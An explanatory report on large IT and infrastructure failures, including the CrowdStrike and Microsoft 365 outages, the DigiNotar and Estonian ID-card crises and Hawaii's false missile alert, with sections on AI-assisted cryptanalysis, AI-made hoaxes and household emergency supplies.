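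When an ordinary program makes this error, usually only that program crashes. CrowdStrike's program runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can monitor almost everything an attacker might do. When kernel software makes the same kind of error, Windows halts the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to large organisations that run essential services.

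CrowdStrike had released similar files before, but those accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. Many customers tested each new version of the program on a few machines first, but this did not protect them because the rule files went to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike could not repair most of the machines remotely. Its program loads early, before malicious software can start, so a crashed machine usually loaded the bad file and crashed again before it could download the corrected one. Someone had to start each machine in a repair mode, delete the bad file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

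If a hospital group has 10,000 crashed machines and 20 technicians who can each repair four an hour, the repairs will take 125 hours, or more than five days of work around the clock. CrowdStrike reported on July 29, ten days after the release, that about 99 percent of the Windows machines running its program were back online.

Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days and took much longer to recover than its main American rivals. Its crew-scheduling software was running again but could not keep up with the backlog of changes. Delta put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which replied that Delta's own decisions had slowed the recovery.

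Hospitals postponed appointments and operations, and many British family doctors could not open patient records. Tully, Dameff and colleagues, the San Diego researchers who had studied the effects of ransomware on neighbouring hospitals, checked whether online services at 2,232 American hospitals had stopped responding. They found disruption at 759, about a third. CrowdStrike disputed their method, which also cannot show whether patients were harmed.

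In Alaska, state troopers warned that many 911 call centres were not working properly and published other numbers to call. In Phoenix, emergency calls still came through, but the dispatch computers were down, so staff had to assign police cars manually.

### A defect that waited until November

Microsoft 365 is office software that organisations rent. It includes Exchange Online for email and calendars, and Teams for chat and meetings. Customers connect to Exchange through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft changed the version of Windows on those servers to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in that change.

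The defect made processes on the same server wait for one another to finish using shared data. Under heavy load, the queue grew until the server stopped responding. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), Microsoft had tested the change mainly on older, weaker machines, which usually fail first, but this defect did more damage on newer machines with more processing power. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

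In November several ordinary events combined to expose it. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft attributed to an unrelated fault in its preliminary report and to planned maintenance in its final one. Teams traffic then moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange uses, and about 15 hours later American offices reached their busiest time of day.

When a gateway server fails an automated health check, its traffic goes elsewhere. This normally protects customers, but here it pushed the failed servers' work onto the rest. If total traffic stays the same, losing 14 percent of the servers leaves each remaining one with 1.16 times its usual work, and losing 80 percent leaves each with five times its usual work. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not.

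The table combines times from Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, all of which draw on Microsoft's reports.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12, about 01:00 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange gateway, and scattered servers begin to fail |
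| 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about Exchange |
| Within about two hours | More than 80 percent of gateway servers stop responding |
| 19:20 | Engineers realise that the cause is missing servers, not extra traffic |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass the problem have not worked |
| November 13, 07:20 | Engineers start to roll out a fix |
| 14:17 | Webmail works again worldwide |
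| 16:10 | The disruption ends |
| November 14, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft's engineers tried the usual fix of undoing recent updates, but this had no effect because the faulty change was four months old. They also struggled to see what was happening, in conditions one Microsoft vice president compared to a "fog of war". According to *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026), they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats because the data they needed was scattered across several internal systems.

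Microsoft now aims to resolve worldwide failures within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to diagnose them. The agents could search scattered data much faster than people can, but they would have to run on systems that do not fail at the same time. The outage disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and, according to Anthropic, affected some services involving Claude.

### Why restarting can cause a second failure

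The outage continued after the servers were turned back on. While a service is down, its users' computers and phones keep trying to connect, and undelivered messages pile up. The combined load makes the first servers to return fail again.

Suppose a service has 100 servers, each able to handle 150 requests a second, and its users normally send 10,000 requests a second. With every server running, each handles 100 and has plenty of room. If engineers restart 10 servers and open them to everyone, each receives 1,000 requests a second and stops. To avoid this, engineers can admit only some of the users at first:

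largest share of users = *n* × *c* / *D*

where *n* is the number of working servers, *c* is what each can handle, and *D* is the total demand. With 10 servers, the share is 10 × 150 / 10,000, or 15 percent.

Repeated requests can keep a service down even after engineers have fixed the original fault and restarted every server. If users and their software retry so often that demand triples to 30,000 requests a second, all 100 servers together can handle only half of it. Programmers can reduce this risk by making software wait longer after each failed attempt, and by randomizing the wait so that millions of devices do not all retry at the same moment.

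Microsoft brought its servers back in batches, starting in the Asia Pacific region and continuing with Europe. The company said in a statement that it had restored services gradually, "validating stability at each stage" (Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*). Spanish grid engineers had likewise reconnected customers in small blocks.

### Working without email

Most organisations' main systems kept running, and staff used telephones, faxes and Bluetooth instead of email (CNA, *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth*, 2026). The outage was therefore much less dangerous than losing electricity or patient records. Baltimore told residents that city services were operating normally but email was delayed. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, said patient care was unaffected. The UK Supreme Court could not receive email, but its online portal and contact forms still worked (ABC News, *Microsoft Outlook outage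 impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026).

British health services had more trouble. Many family doctors, pharmacies and ambulance services asked patients to contact them by other means (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*). Some pharmacies could not reach doctors' practices through the health service's email (Marshall, 2026, *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage*), and their trade association warned that prescriptions might take longer. In Scotland, the outage affected at least 17 public bodies (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted*). NBC reported that some doctors could not send patients important news about medication changes.

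The outage also contributed to a chemical accident. At a hotel in Brühl, Germany, a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into the swimming pool. Sensors detected it, but the email warning never arrived. Chlorine gas escaped, paramedics checked more than 15 people, and five went to hospital (Heaton, 2026, *Email stopped for a day*). Some headlines counted everyone checked as injured.

The hotel's staff could not tell a missing warning from an ordinary day. An hourly message confirming that all is well would solve this, because staff would know to check the pool when one did not arrive. A device that stops the dosing pump at a set chlorine level would be better still, because it works without email or a person.

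IT administrators lost some of the tools they would use in an emergency. The outage disrupted Intune, which they use to manage laptops and phones, and Defender, which screens for attacks. It also affected the admin centre, the website where they check what is wrong, although Microsoft's public messages kept directing them there for details. If an attacker had struck during the outage, defenders would have had fewer warnings and less control. Criminals can also send fake outage notices that ask people to log in, and Heaton advises firms to warn staff about these. Staff should have colleagues' and suppliers' phone numbers on paper so that they can check such a notice without using the failed system.

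### Was it really an accident?

Microsoft said on November 13 that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Within days, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for hours, customers of several banks had trouble with transactions, and internal systems failed at the National Security Agency. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes how many Americans began to suspect a hidden attack. The activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries, without evidence, and urged people to keep cash. Karoline Leavitt, a former White House press secretary, admitted checking her bank account "with a little bit of worry".

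Officials said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or malicious, and President Trump blamed the aviation failure on "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". Senior politicians from both parties still asked for briefings. One of the other events, involving JPMorgan Chase customers' data, was a cybersecurity incident, which made the official statements harder to believe. Officials had to explain that hackers were behind that incident but probably not the rest.

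A cluster like this could plausibly be a coincidence. If 50 newsworthy outages happened at random times each year, the chance of five or more falling in a particular ten-day period would be only about 1.3 percent. But a year has 36 such periods, so about 38 percent of years would contain at least one cluster of this size. After a big outage, journalists also report smaller ones that they would normally ignore.

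The failures could also be related without being an attack. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security, told Newsweek that fixing a security weakness can knock other systems offline. CrowdStrike's file was meant to improve security, Microsoft's defect was in a fix, and officials said the aviation failure began during an upgrade. If AI helps attackers find weaknesses faster, suppliers will have to release more fixes with less time to test them, and accidents like these may become more common.

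Microsoft's explanation was also much harder for outsiders to check than CrowdStrike's. The faulty CrowdStrike file was on customers' own computers, so independent engineers could examine it the same day and see how it caused the crash. Microsoft's defect was on servers that only its own staff could inspect. Microsoft's account also changed as its engineers learned more, from heavy load to servers failing health checks, then a network upgrade, and finally a Windows defect. These descriptions are largely compatible, but people who already suspected a cover-up could easily take them for excuses.

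Microsoft's detailed reports suggest that an accident is much more likely than an attack, because they describe a specific mechanism that fits the pattern of failures. But the company was investigating itself, and at first it shared the reports only with customers' administrators. Independent investigators with access to the servers' records could settle more doubts, as Europe's expert panel did after the Iberian blackout. They would need months, so officials have to speak before anyone can be certain. "We have found no sign of an attack so far" is safer than a flat denial, because it remains true even if investigators find evidence of an attack later.

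Keeping some cash is sensible whether or not an attack is under way, because card payments fail for many reasons. But a sudden rush to withdraw cash could empty the cash machines.

### Would a second supplier help?

Some organisations avoided the outage. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that those running Microsoft's email software on their own servers were unaffected. Northern Ireland's health service, unlike those in England, Scotland and Wales, does not rely mainly on Microsoft.

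A firm that avoids Microsoft can still depend on it. *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) reports disruption at firms that were not Microsoft customers. If half of an office's contacts use Microsoft, the office cannot email those contacts during a Microsoft outage, whichever supplier it uses.

Diversification is more useful when failures need repair by hand. Suppose the hospital group with 10,000 machines put CrowdStrike's program on half of them and a rival's on the other half. The same faulty file would stop 5,000 machines, and the technicians would finish in 62.5 hours instead of 125. Half as many machines would be down for half as long on average, so total downtime would fall by three quarters. Even if using two suppliers doubled the number of such failures, the group would lose only half as much time as with one supplier, and each ward could keep some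 working computers.

The drawbacks are considerable. The group has to pay for two products, train staff on both, and trust a second company with access to the core of its machines. Attackers can look for a flaw in either product. Running email in-house is also risky, because a small IT department may fix weaknesses more slowly than Microsoft does. In early 2021 attackers broke into the email servers of tens of thousands of organisations that ran Microsoft's software themselves, but the online version was not affected.

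A backup supplier can also share a hidden component with the main one. Microsoft calls its two gateway systems independent, and most people's chats and meetings kept working because Teams could move between them. But the move put Teams on the same gateway as Exchange and helped bring Exchange down. Exchange was too large to move to the other gateway. Organisations that buy from two suppliers should therefore ask whether both use the same data centre, login service or security software. They should also ask whether the second supplier has enough capacity for them, since Kyivstar's rivals in Ukraine could not have absorbed all its customers.

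Staff have to be able to make the switch, too. Suppose an organisation's main email service is down for *u* hours a year while the backup still works, and both are down for *h* hours because of something they share. If staff manage to switch in a proportion *s* of outages, the organisation loses

hours per year = *h* + *u* × (1 − *s*)

If *u* is 8 hours and *h* is 1, the organisation loses 9 hours a year without a backup. If staff always switch successfully and at once, it loses 1. If they switch only half the time, because nobody remembers the password or the contact list is out of date, it loses 5. In this example, better practice could save four more hours, while removing the shared component would save one.

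For most offices, a complete second email system probably isn't worth the cost of running it and training staff. They can get much of the benefit from a telephone list, a web form on a separate system and an occasional afternoon without email. Hospitals, emergency call centres and grid operators have more reason to pay for a full alternative, and they should use it for some real work every month. Lawyers were already using the UK Supreme Court's portal before the outage, so the court did not have to teach anyone to use it that day.

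## The Netherlands 2011 and Estonia 2017: working systems that could no longer be trusted

Microsoft's customers could tell when their email was back, whereas when a system keeps running but may no longer be trustworthy, someone has to decide whether people should keep using it, and later whether it is safe again. The Dutch government faced this decision in September 2011, after intruders issued false digital certificates. Estonia faced it in 2017, when researchers found that strangers might be able to work out the secret keys in its identity cards. In Hawaii in 2018, officials had minutes to correct a single false missile alert.

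### How a browser decides whom to believe

A browser comes with a list of the certificate authorities it trusts. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, was one of about 500 in 2011, according to *Cyber attack on Europe exposes big flaws in Internet security* (Dilanian, 2011). Any authority could issue a certificate for any website, so a break-in at one of them endangered users of every website. If each of 500 authorities had an independent 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a break-in for a year, the chance that all of them would avoid one was 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

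DigiNotar sold ordinary certificates to businesses and, under stricter rules, certificates for government services. It detected an intruder on June 19, 2011, but did not tell the government. On July 10 the intruder created a false certificate for Google, and in August someone used it to intercept Google users' connections. Two ministers gave these dates in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011). Investigators eventually found 531 false certificates. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that the attack on Google's users affected 298,140 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

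Google's browser, Chrome, exposed the fraud because it had a separate built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. On August 27 a user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Two days later, ten weeks after DigiNotar found the intruder, the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, Govcert.

An authority can revoke a single certificate, and browsers that check with the authority will then reject it. But the authority has to know which certificates are false, and DigiNotar at first reported only about a dozen. According to investigators at Fox-IT, DigiNotar in effect revoked the rest on September 1 by changing the service that answers browsers' queries. Even then, an attacker who controlled a victim's connection could block the query, and many browsers accepted the certificate if they got no answer. Browser makers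 could block the false certificates more reliably by removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, but their browsers would then also reject every genuine certificate it had signed.

### Why the Netherlands could not revoke everything at once

DigiNotar told Govcert on August 30 that the break-in affected only its ordinary certificates. The government vouched for DigiNotar's government certificates, so browser makers blocked only the ordinary ones, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack puts cyberwar on the map*. Three days later Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates as well.

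At 1 a.m. on Saturday, September 3, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, said on television that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and could not guarantee that its own websites were reliable. The state also took over running DigiNotar's systems. Nobody had proved that any government certificate was false. Donner later told parliament that 2 percent uncertainty had been enough to treat them all as unreliable (Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2011)).

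The government nevertheless let many of these certificates keep working. Tens of thousands were in use, many of them on computers that exchanged tax, court or land records automatically. A person who sees a browser warning can telephone the office instead, but a server that does not trust a certificate refuses the connection, and the document does not arrive. CIO reported that Donner therefore wanted to replace website certificates within days and allow longer for links between computers.

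The plan depended on Microsoft, which intended to release an update on Tuesday, September 6, that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. The justice ministry inspectorate's evaluation of the crisis response, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, describes the officials' dilemma that weekend. People would stop believing the government if officials called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption.

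Microsoft hesitated because delaying the update could make it look less careful than its rivals. On Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week, while the rest of the world received it automatically. It then withdrew from a planned joint press release because it did not want to appear to let a government steer its security decisions.

For that week, many computers in the Netherlands kept accepting certificates that the government had publicly disowned. Nico van Eijk, a law professor, asks in SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013) how ministers weighed continuity against this risk. He also finds no clear legal basis for the government to take over the company or negotiate with Microsoft. The extra week appears to have done no harm, since ministers had seen no sign of misuse in the Netherlands. But the attackers seem to have wanted to spy on Iranians, and someone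 who wanted to disrupt Dutch public services could have made much more use of the time.

### Paper, patience and travelling experts

According to Dilanian, the justice minister told the public that the only secure ways to communicate with the government were pen, paper and fax. Lawyers exchanged documents with the courts on paper. The tax authority promised leniency to people whose returns were late because of the incident.

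Officials let each organisation arrange its own new certificates, first come, first served. A central queue would have created a large bureaucracy and arguments about who should go first. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace. Many small municipalities struggled, so the government assembled seven teams of specialists to help them. About 29 percent of municipalities were still not ready the day before the postponed update.

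When the update arrived on September 13, online services failed in a few municipalities. Most critical systems had already switched over or had a workable fallback, ministers reported in a second letter with the same title, Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011). The tax authority and some other organisations manually blocked the update to gain time. New on-board computers for taxis, which were to use DigiNotar certificates, arrived about six months late.

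The short list of failures does not support Dilanian's claim that the crisis threw Dutch communications "into chaos", and Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie found that news coverage stayed fairly calm. However, the inspectorate belongs to a ministry that helped run the response, and it did not examine how municipalities and businesses coped.

The government declared DigiD, its login for citizens, safe again on September 6, after replacing and testing its certificates. It gave updates on a government website and a free telephone line. The telephone and television were important because the minister had just said he could not vouch for government websites.

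### Estonia's identity cards

An Estonian identity card contains a chip with secret keys that the holder uses to log in to services, sign contracts and vote online. Each secret key has a matching public key that others use to check the holder's signatures. On August 30, 2017, an international team of researchers warned the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) that the chips generated weak keys. Anyone with enough computing power could calculate a secret key from its public key and impersonate the holder without the card.

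Officials called the risk theoretical. Experts estimated that cracking all 750,000 or so cards would cost about €60 billion, according to The Baltic Times' *ID card security risk causes no changes in attitudes towards e-voting* (2017). That works out at €80,000 per card. Few thieves would pay that much to impersonate an ordinary citizen, but a foreign state might well pay it to forge a minister's digital signature.

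| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 30, 2017 | Researchers warn RIA |
| September 5 | The prime minister announces the flaw |
| October 15 | Local elections, with internet voting |
| October 25 | RIA releases a software update |
| October 31 | Large-scale renewal begins, with technical problems |
| November 3 | Police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| December 8 | Holders have renewed 327,000 cards |
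| April 1, 2018 | Police permanently revoke the rest |

The dates for the renewal come from RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

The Estonian government disclosed the flaw within six days, before it had a fix and weeks before an election. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts who had worked on the crisis, reports that the government had kept quiet about a similar problem in 2011. Slides published by the Latvian emergency team CERT.LV describe openness as the only way to keep credibility and cooperation. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said the state stood behind its digital services. His party had long opposed internet voting, so people had less reason to suspect him of protecting a favourite project.

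For two months the cards worked as usual. The newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna reported that the police would void all of them if RIA confirmed that someone had cracked even one. That might have been too late, because a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine, and a careful thief could use the key for some time before a victim complained.

Estonia was lucky that the chips also supported a second method of generating keys, which did not have the flaw. The update switched each card to this method. People with a card reader could renew at home, and others went to a police service point. Estonia could also suspend certificates and reactivate the cards after an update, whereas other countries with the same chips revoked their certificates.

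The service points filled with people who rarely used their cards electronically, which delayed those who needed the cards for work. Valtna-Dvořák reports that officials tried to give certain users priority online but ran into technical difficulties. They also knew too little about who depended on the card. In an exercise earlier that year, only one institution had reported even a mild dependence. When officials asked again during the crisis, this time about losing every card, institutions found dependencies everywhere.

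If the system could renew 10,000 cards a day, renewing 760,000 would take 76 days, and in random order the average holder would wait 38 days. If the 200,000 people who depend most on their cards, such as doctors, went first, they would wait 10 days on average and everyone else 48, leaving the overall average at 38. Some interviewed experts wanted this kind of priority, while others felt the state should treat all cardholders equally. The Dutch could avoid that argument because most old certificates kept working while organisations replaced them, but first come, first served is much harder to defend after a mass suspension.

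Police suspended the cards four days after the date the researchers had planned to publish their method. People could then log in with Mobile-ID, a similar key on a phone's SIM card, but activating it required a valid identity card. Anyone who had not set it up in advance had to visit a service point, where there were already queues. Mobile-ID gained only 26,000 users, reaching 160,000. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concludes that handwritten signatures and in-person visits were no longer an acceptable alternative for most of the nearly 5,000 services using the card.

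### Did Estonians lose confidence?

By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, about 95 percent of those in electronic use. Almost 300,000 cards lost their certificates but remained valid for travel. Most of these had gone unused electronically for a year. RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw (RIA, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, 2018).

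The pollster Kantar Emor asked Estonians in April 2017 which online services they considered necessary, and repeated the question with 1,468 people just after the announcement. Support for online banking and tax returns stayed above 97 percent. The share who considered internet voting necessary fell from 66.9 to 63.8 percent, and the share who considered it unnecessary rose from 27.6 to 31.8 percent. If the April survey was about the same size, the fall could be due to chance, but the small rise is probably real.

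The survey took place before the suspension and asked what people found necessary, which is not quite the same as what they trusted. The local elections in October are better evidence. Valtna-Dvořák reports that more people voted online in them than ever before. The renewals are harder to interpret, because people who need a card for banking, medicine and tax will renew it whether or not they trust it. Some of her interviewees thought that trust in technology in general had declined, but that convenience mattered more to most people.

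### Hawaii: 38 minutes

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a ballistic missile warning that ended "This is not a drill." A state employee had sent it during an exercise after mistaking a recorded message for news of a real attack. The Federal Communications Commission found that the recording contained the same phrase.

Officials confirmed with the military within a few minutes that there was no missile. The state's emergency agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45. Staff had no correction ready and lost time working out whether they needed federal approval to send one. Governor David Ige later admitted he had not known his Twitter password.

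In the meantime, people called their families and searched for confirmation. Some hid in bathtubs, cupboards and garages, and one widely shared video shows children climbing down into a storm drain. In many places the outdoor sirens did not sound, which made some residents doubt the alert.

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before and the 38 minutes after the correction. At first people mostly tried to understand the alert, check it and pass it on. Afterwards, many criticised the authorities and wrote that they no longer trusted them. In another Twitter study, Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver found that expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes during the false alarm.

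Angry posts cannot show whether people would ignore the next alert. Research on American tornado warnings is more useful, but its results conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues later surveyed residents of south-eastern states and found no clear link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether residents took protective action. Hawaii's alert was a single mistake that officials explained, so it may do less lasting damage than years of unnecessary warnings.

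### Deciding when to stop and when to start again

Officials should stop using a doubtful system when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping:

*p* × *H* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance of serious misuse on a given day, *H* is the harm it would do, and *S* is the cost of a day without the system. If misuse would cost €200 million and each day without the system costs €5 million, officials should stop using the system once the daily chance of misuse exceeds 2.5 percent. If most users then get a replacement and *S* falls to €1 million, the threshold drops to 0.5 percent.

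Waiting therefore makes sense only while it makes stopping less disruptive, as it did when Dutch organisations were replacing their certificates. Waiting helped Estonia because engineers were preparing the update, but the risk would rise sharply once the researchers published their method. In Hawaii a correction would have done almost no harm, so every minute of delay was a mistake. Nobody knows *p* precisely in a real crisis, but officials can still agree beforehand on what evidence would make them stop and who decides.

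A system's operator should not be the only one who can declare it sound. DigiNotar's assurance about its government certificates lasted three days, and Estonia's flawed cards had passed official certification. Outsiders found the problem both times. A declaration would be more convincing if it came from an official with the authority to make it and was supported by tests that the supplier did not run and that other experts can repeat. The official should also say what has changed since the warning, as the Dutch did by explaining that they had replaced DigiD's certificates.

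The declaration also has to reach people through a channel they already use and still trust after the failure. Hawaii's denial on social media did not reach everyone whose phone had shown the alert. An agency that can send an alarm to every phone should have a correction ready to send through the same system, and a second channel, such as radio, in case someone has taken over the first.

### AI and the keys now in use

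In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

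HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They could act so fast because nobody had deployed it (*S*, in the terms above, was close to zero). If researchers found a similar flaw in a signature that phones, banks and controllers already use, replacing it would be more like Estonia's renewal, but on a far larger scale. Many of the devices would also be impossible to update remotely.

The second result concerns RSA, a much older method that is still widely used. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896, a 270-digit test number, had been factored with Claude's help. RSA-260, a slightly smaller test number, had been factored only 16 days earlier.

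RSA-896 is 896 bits long, while websites' RSA keys normally have at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key takes roughly 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, by the standard formula for the number field sieve, which has long been the best general method for ordinary computers. A 1,024-bit key, which some old equipment still uses, takes only about 30 times as much. Owners of such equipment should replace it soon, but the result does not make it feasible to break the keys of ordinary bank websites. A much better factoring method could change that, and the formula cannot be used to predict when someone might find one.

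Badly made keys are a more immediate danger. Estonia's cards had 2,048-bit keys, yet breaking one would have cost only tens of thousands of euros because of how the chip chose its prime numbers. An AI that found a similar fault in a common chip or program could endanger millions of keys without any advance in factoring.

### AI-made falsehoods during emergencies

AI can also mislead people without breaking any cryptographic key. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media, and American share prices dipped. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and prices recovered within minutes.

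In December 2025, a picture that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, appeared online after a small earthquake. The rail operator, Network Rail, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, which was undamaged. A BBC journalist's check suggested that the picture was made with AI. Stopping the trains was reasonable, since a short delay does far less harm than a derailment. But if someone posted fake pictures of 50 bridges, inspectors would take much longer to check them all and might be slower to respond to a report of real damage.

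In an experiment by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues, published in 2023, 697 people judged short social media posts. They were slightly worse at recognising false posts written by an AI model than those written by people. The participants were not in an emergency, when people have less time to check. There is still little evidence of how often AI-made falsehoods change what people do in a disaster, or whether they have cost lives.

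An official message with a valid digital signature is hard to fake, however convincing AI-made text, voices and pictures become. But a signature proves only who sent a message. Hawaii's false alert came from the state's own emergency agency, so a signature would have made it more believable.

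## What households and neighbours can do

People who lose electricity, water or telephones at first have to rely on what they have at home and on their neighbours. Keeping a few days' water, food and medicine probably helps most households and leaves more public help for people without supplies. But researchers have found little direct evidence of the benefit, and the usual supplies don't protect against cold, which caused by far the most deaths when the Texas grid failed in 2021.

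### What governments advise

In March 2025 the European Commission said it would "develop guidelines to reach a population self-sufficiency of minimum 72 hours". This was a target for national governments to pursue, although headlines such as Cyprus Mail's *EU tells the public to hold 72 hours of emergency supplies* (2025) made it sound like an order. Euronews (2025) noted that several governments already had guidelines, with different periods. Sweden's civil defence brochure, which went to every household in late 2024, advises people to prepare for at least a week. Germany's civil protection office has long recommended ten days.

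The lists are similar. The American one, on the government website Ready.gov, starts with a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day and several days of food that will keep without a fridge. It adds a torch, a first-aid kit, spare batteries, a tin opener, and a battery-powered or hand-crank radio. It also suggests medicines and cash.

In May 2025 the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child, enough for about three days. Small notes are best, because a shop without a working till may have no change.

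Eunews (2025) mentions longwave radios among the items for the European kit. Buyers should check which longwave stations they can receive, since Germany's national station, Deutschlandfunk, stopped broadcasting on longwave at the end of 2014.

Estimates of how many people follow such advice depend on what researchers count. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* (2018) reports that 89 percent of respondents had a working torch, 71 percent had three days of food and 59 percent had three days of water. While 58 percent had all three, only 46 percent thought their household was prepared. Most expected to get their news by phone during a power cut, and only 35 percent by radio or battery-operated television. *The Effectiveness of Two Interventions for Improving Knowledge of Emergency Preparedness* cites research estimating that 40 to 50 percent of American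 households are prepared. None of these figures show whether Europeans have acted on the 2025 advice.

### How much water, and what it saves a city

A person needs about 3 litres of water a day for drinking and simple cooking. Four people therefore need 36 litres for three days, or 84 litres for the week that Sweden advises people to prepare for. Six 1.5-litre bottles per person would cover the three days.

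The stock also helps people who don't have one. If a city of *N* people loses its water supply, each person needs *q* litres a day, and a share *f* can supply themselves, the authorities have to deliver

litres per day = *N* × *q* × (1 − *f*)

If nobody in a city of 500,000 has stored water, the city needs to deliver 1.5 million litres a day. If 40 percent of people can supply themselves, that falls to 0.9 million litres, or 60 deliveries by 15,000-litre tanker instead of 100. If the city can manage only 60 deliveries, those household stocks would give everyone enough water on the first day, when 200,000 people would otherwise get none.

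This works only if people with water at home stay out of the queue. If half of them collect public water anyway, to save their own, the city still has to deliver 1.2 million litres a day. When three-day stocks run out, demand returns to 1.5 million litres on the fourth day. By then the stocks have saved 1.8 million litres and given the city three days to find more tankers.

Stored water is also useful when the taps still run but the water may be unsafe, for example after an attacker changes the chlorine dose. Filling the bath after a warning is sensible in an ordinary power cut, but in this case the tap water may already be contaminated. Households can't realistically store enough water for a long outage. After Hurricane Maria, the average household in Puerto Rico went 68 days without water. Over that time, four people would have needed 816 litres for drinking and cooking alone, which weighs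 more than 800 kilograms.

### Do supplies change what happens to people?

In *Lack of evidence supporting the effectiveness of disaster supply kits*, Heagele (2016) reviewed the American research and found that nobody had tested whether disaster supply kits work. Many studies had instead measured whether people owned one. *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* lists several of these studies, including one on whether a zombie-themed campaign made young people intend to pack a bag. Heagele also found that professional bodies did not agree on what a kit should contain, but thought governments should keep recommending kits while researchers looked for evidence.

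Later studies did compare people with and without supplies. Clay, Goetschius and colleagues (2019), in *Does Preparedness Matter?*, interviewed 1,114 New York households 21 to 34 months after Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of the city in 2012. People who had a kit, a plan or spare medicine did no better, and some did worse. Those with an evacuation plan had 2.4 times the odds of saying they had not recovered, and 1.4 times the odds of property damage.

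People who live near the sea are probably more likely both to make an evacuation plan and to suffer damage, which would explain the link without the plan causing the damage. Similarly, people with a reserve of medicine had 2.3 times the odds of using medical services, but people who keep a reserve are often ill to begin with. *Disaster preparedness among medically vulnerable populations* found that respondents to an American health survey who were in poor health were less likely than others to have a full set of supplies but more likely to have three days of medicine.

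In *Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency*, Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues (2025) used 1,342 survey responses from south-west Florida after Hurricane Ian to test whether households with a kit were less likely to leave home for medicine. After adjusting for other differences, they found an odds ratio of 1.27, with a 95 percent range from 0.81 to 2.02. These results are consistent with the kits reducing such trips by a useful amount or having no effect. The researchers also did not know whether the kits contained any medicine, and a kit without it would not save anyone a trip to the pharmacy.

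Programmes that encourage people to prepare have an equally uncertain record. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* reviewed 17 studies and found no clear effect on the supplies people kept. It estimated that the programmes multiplied the odds of keeping supplies by about six, but the range, from 0.13 to 284, is so wide that the estimate provides almost no information.

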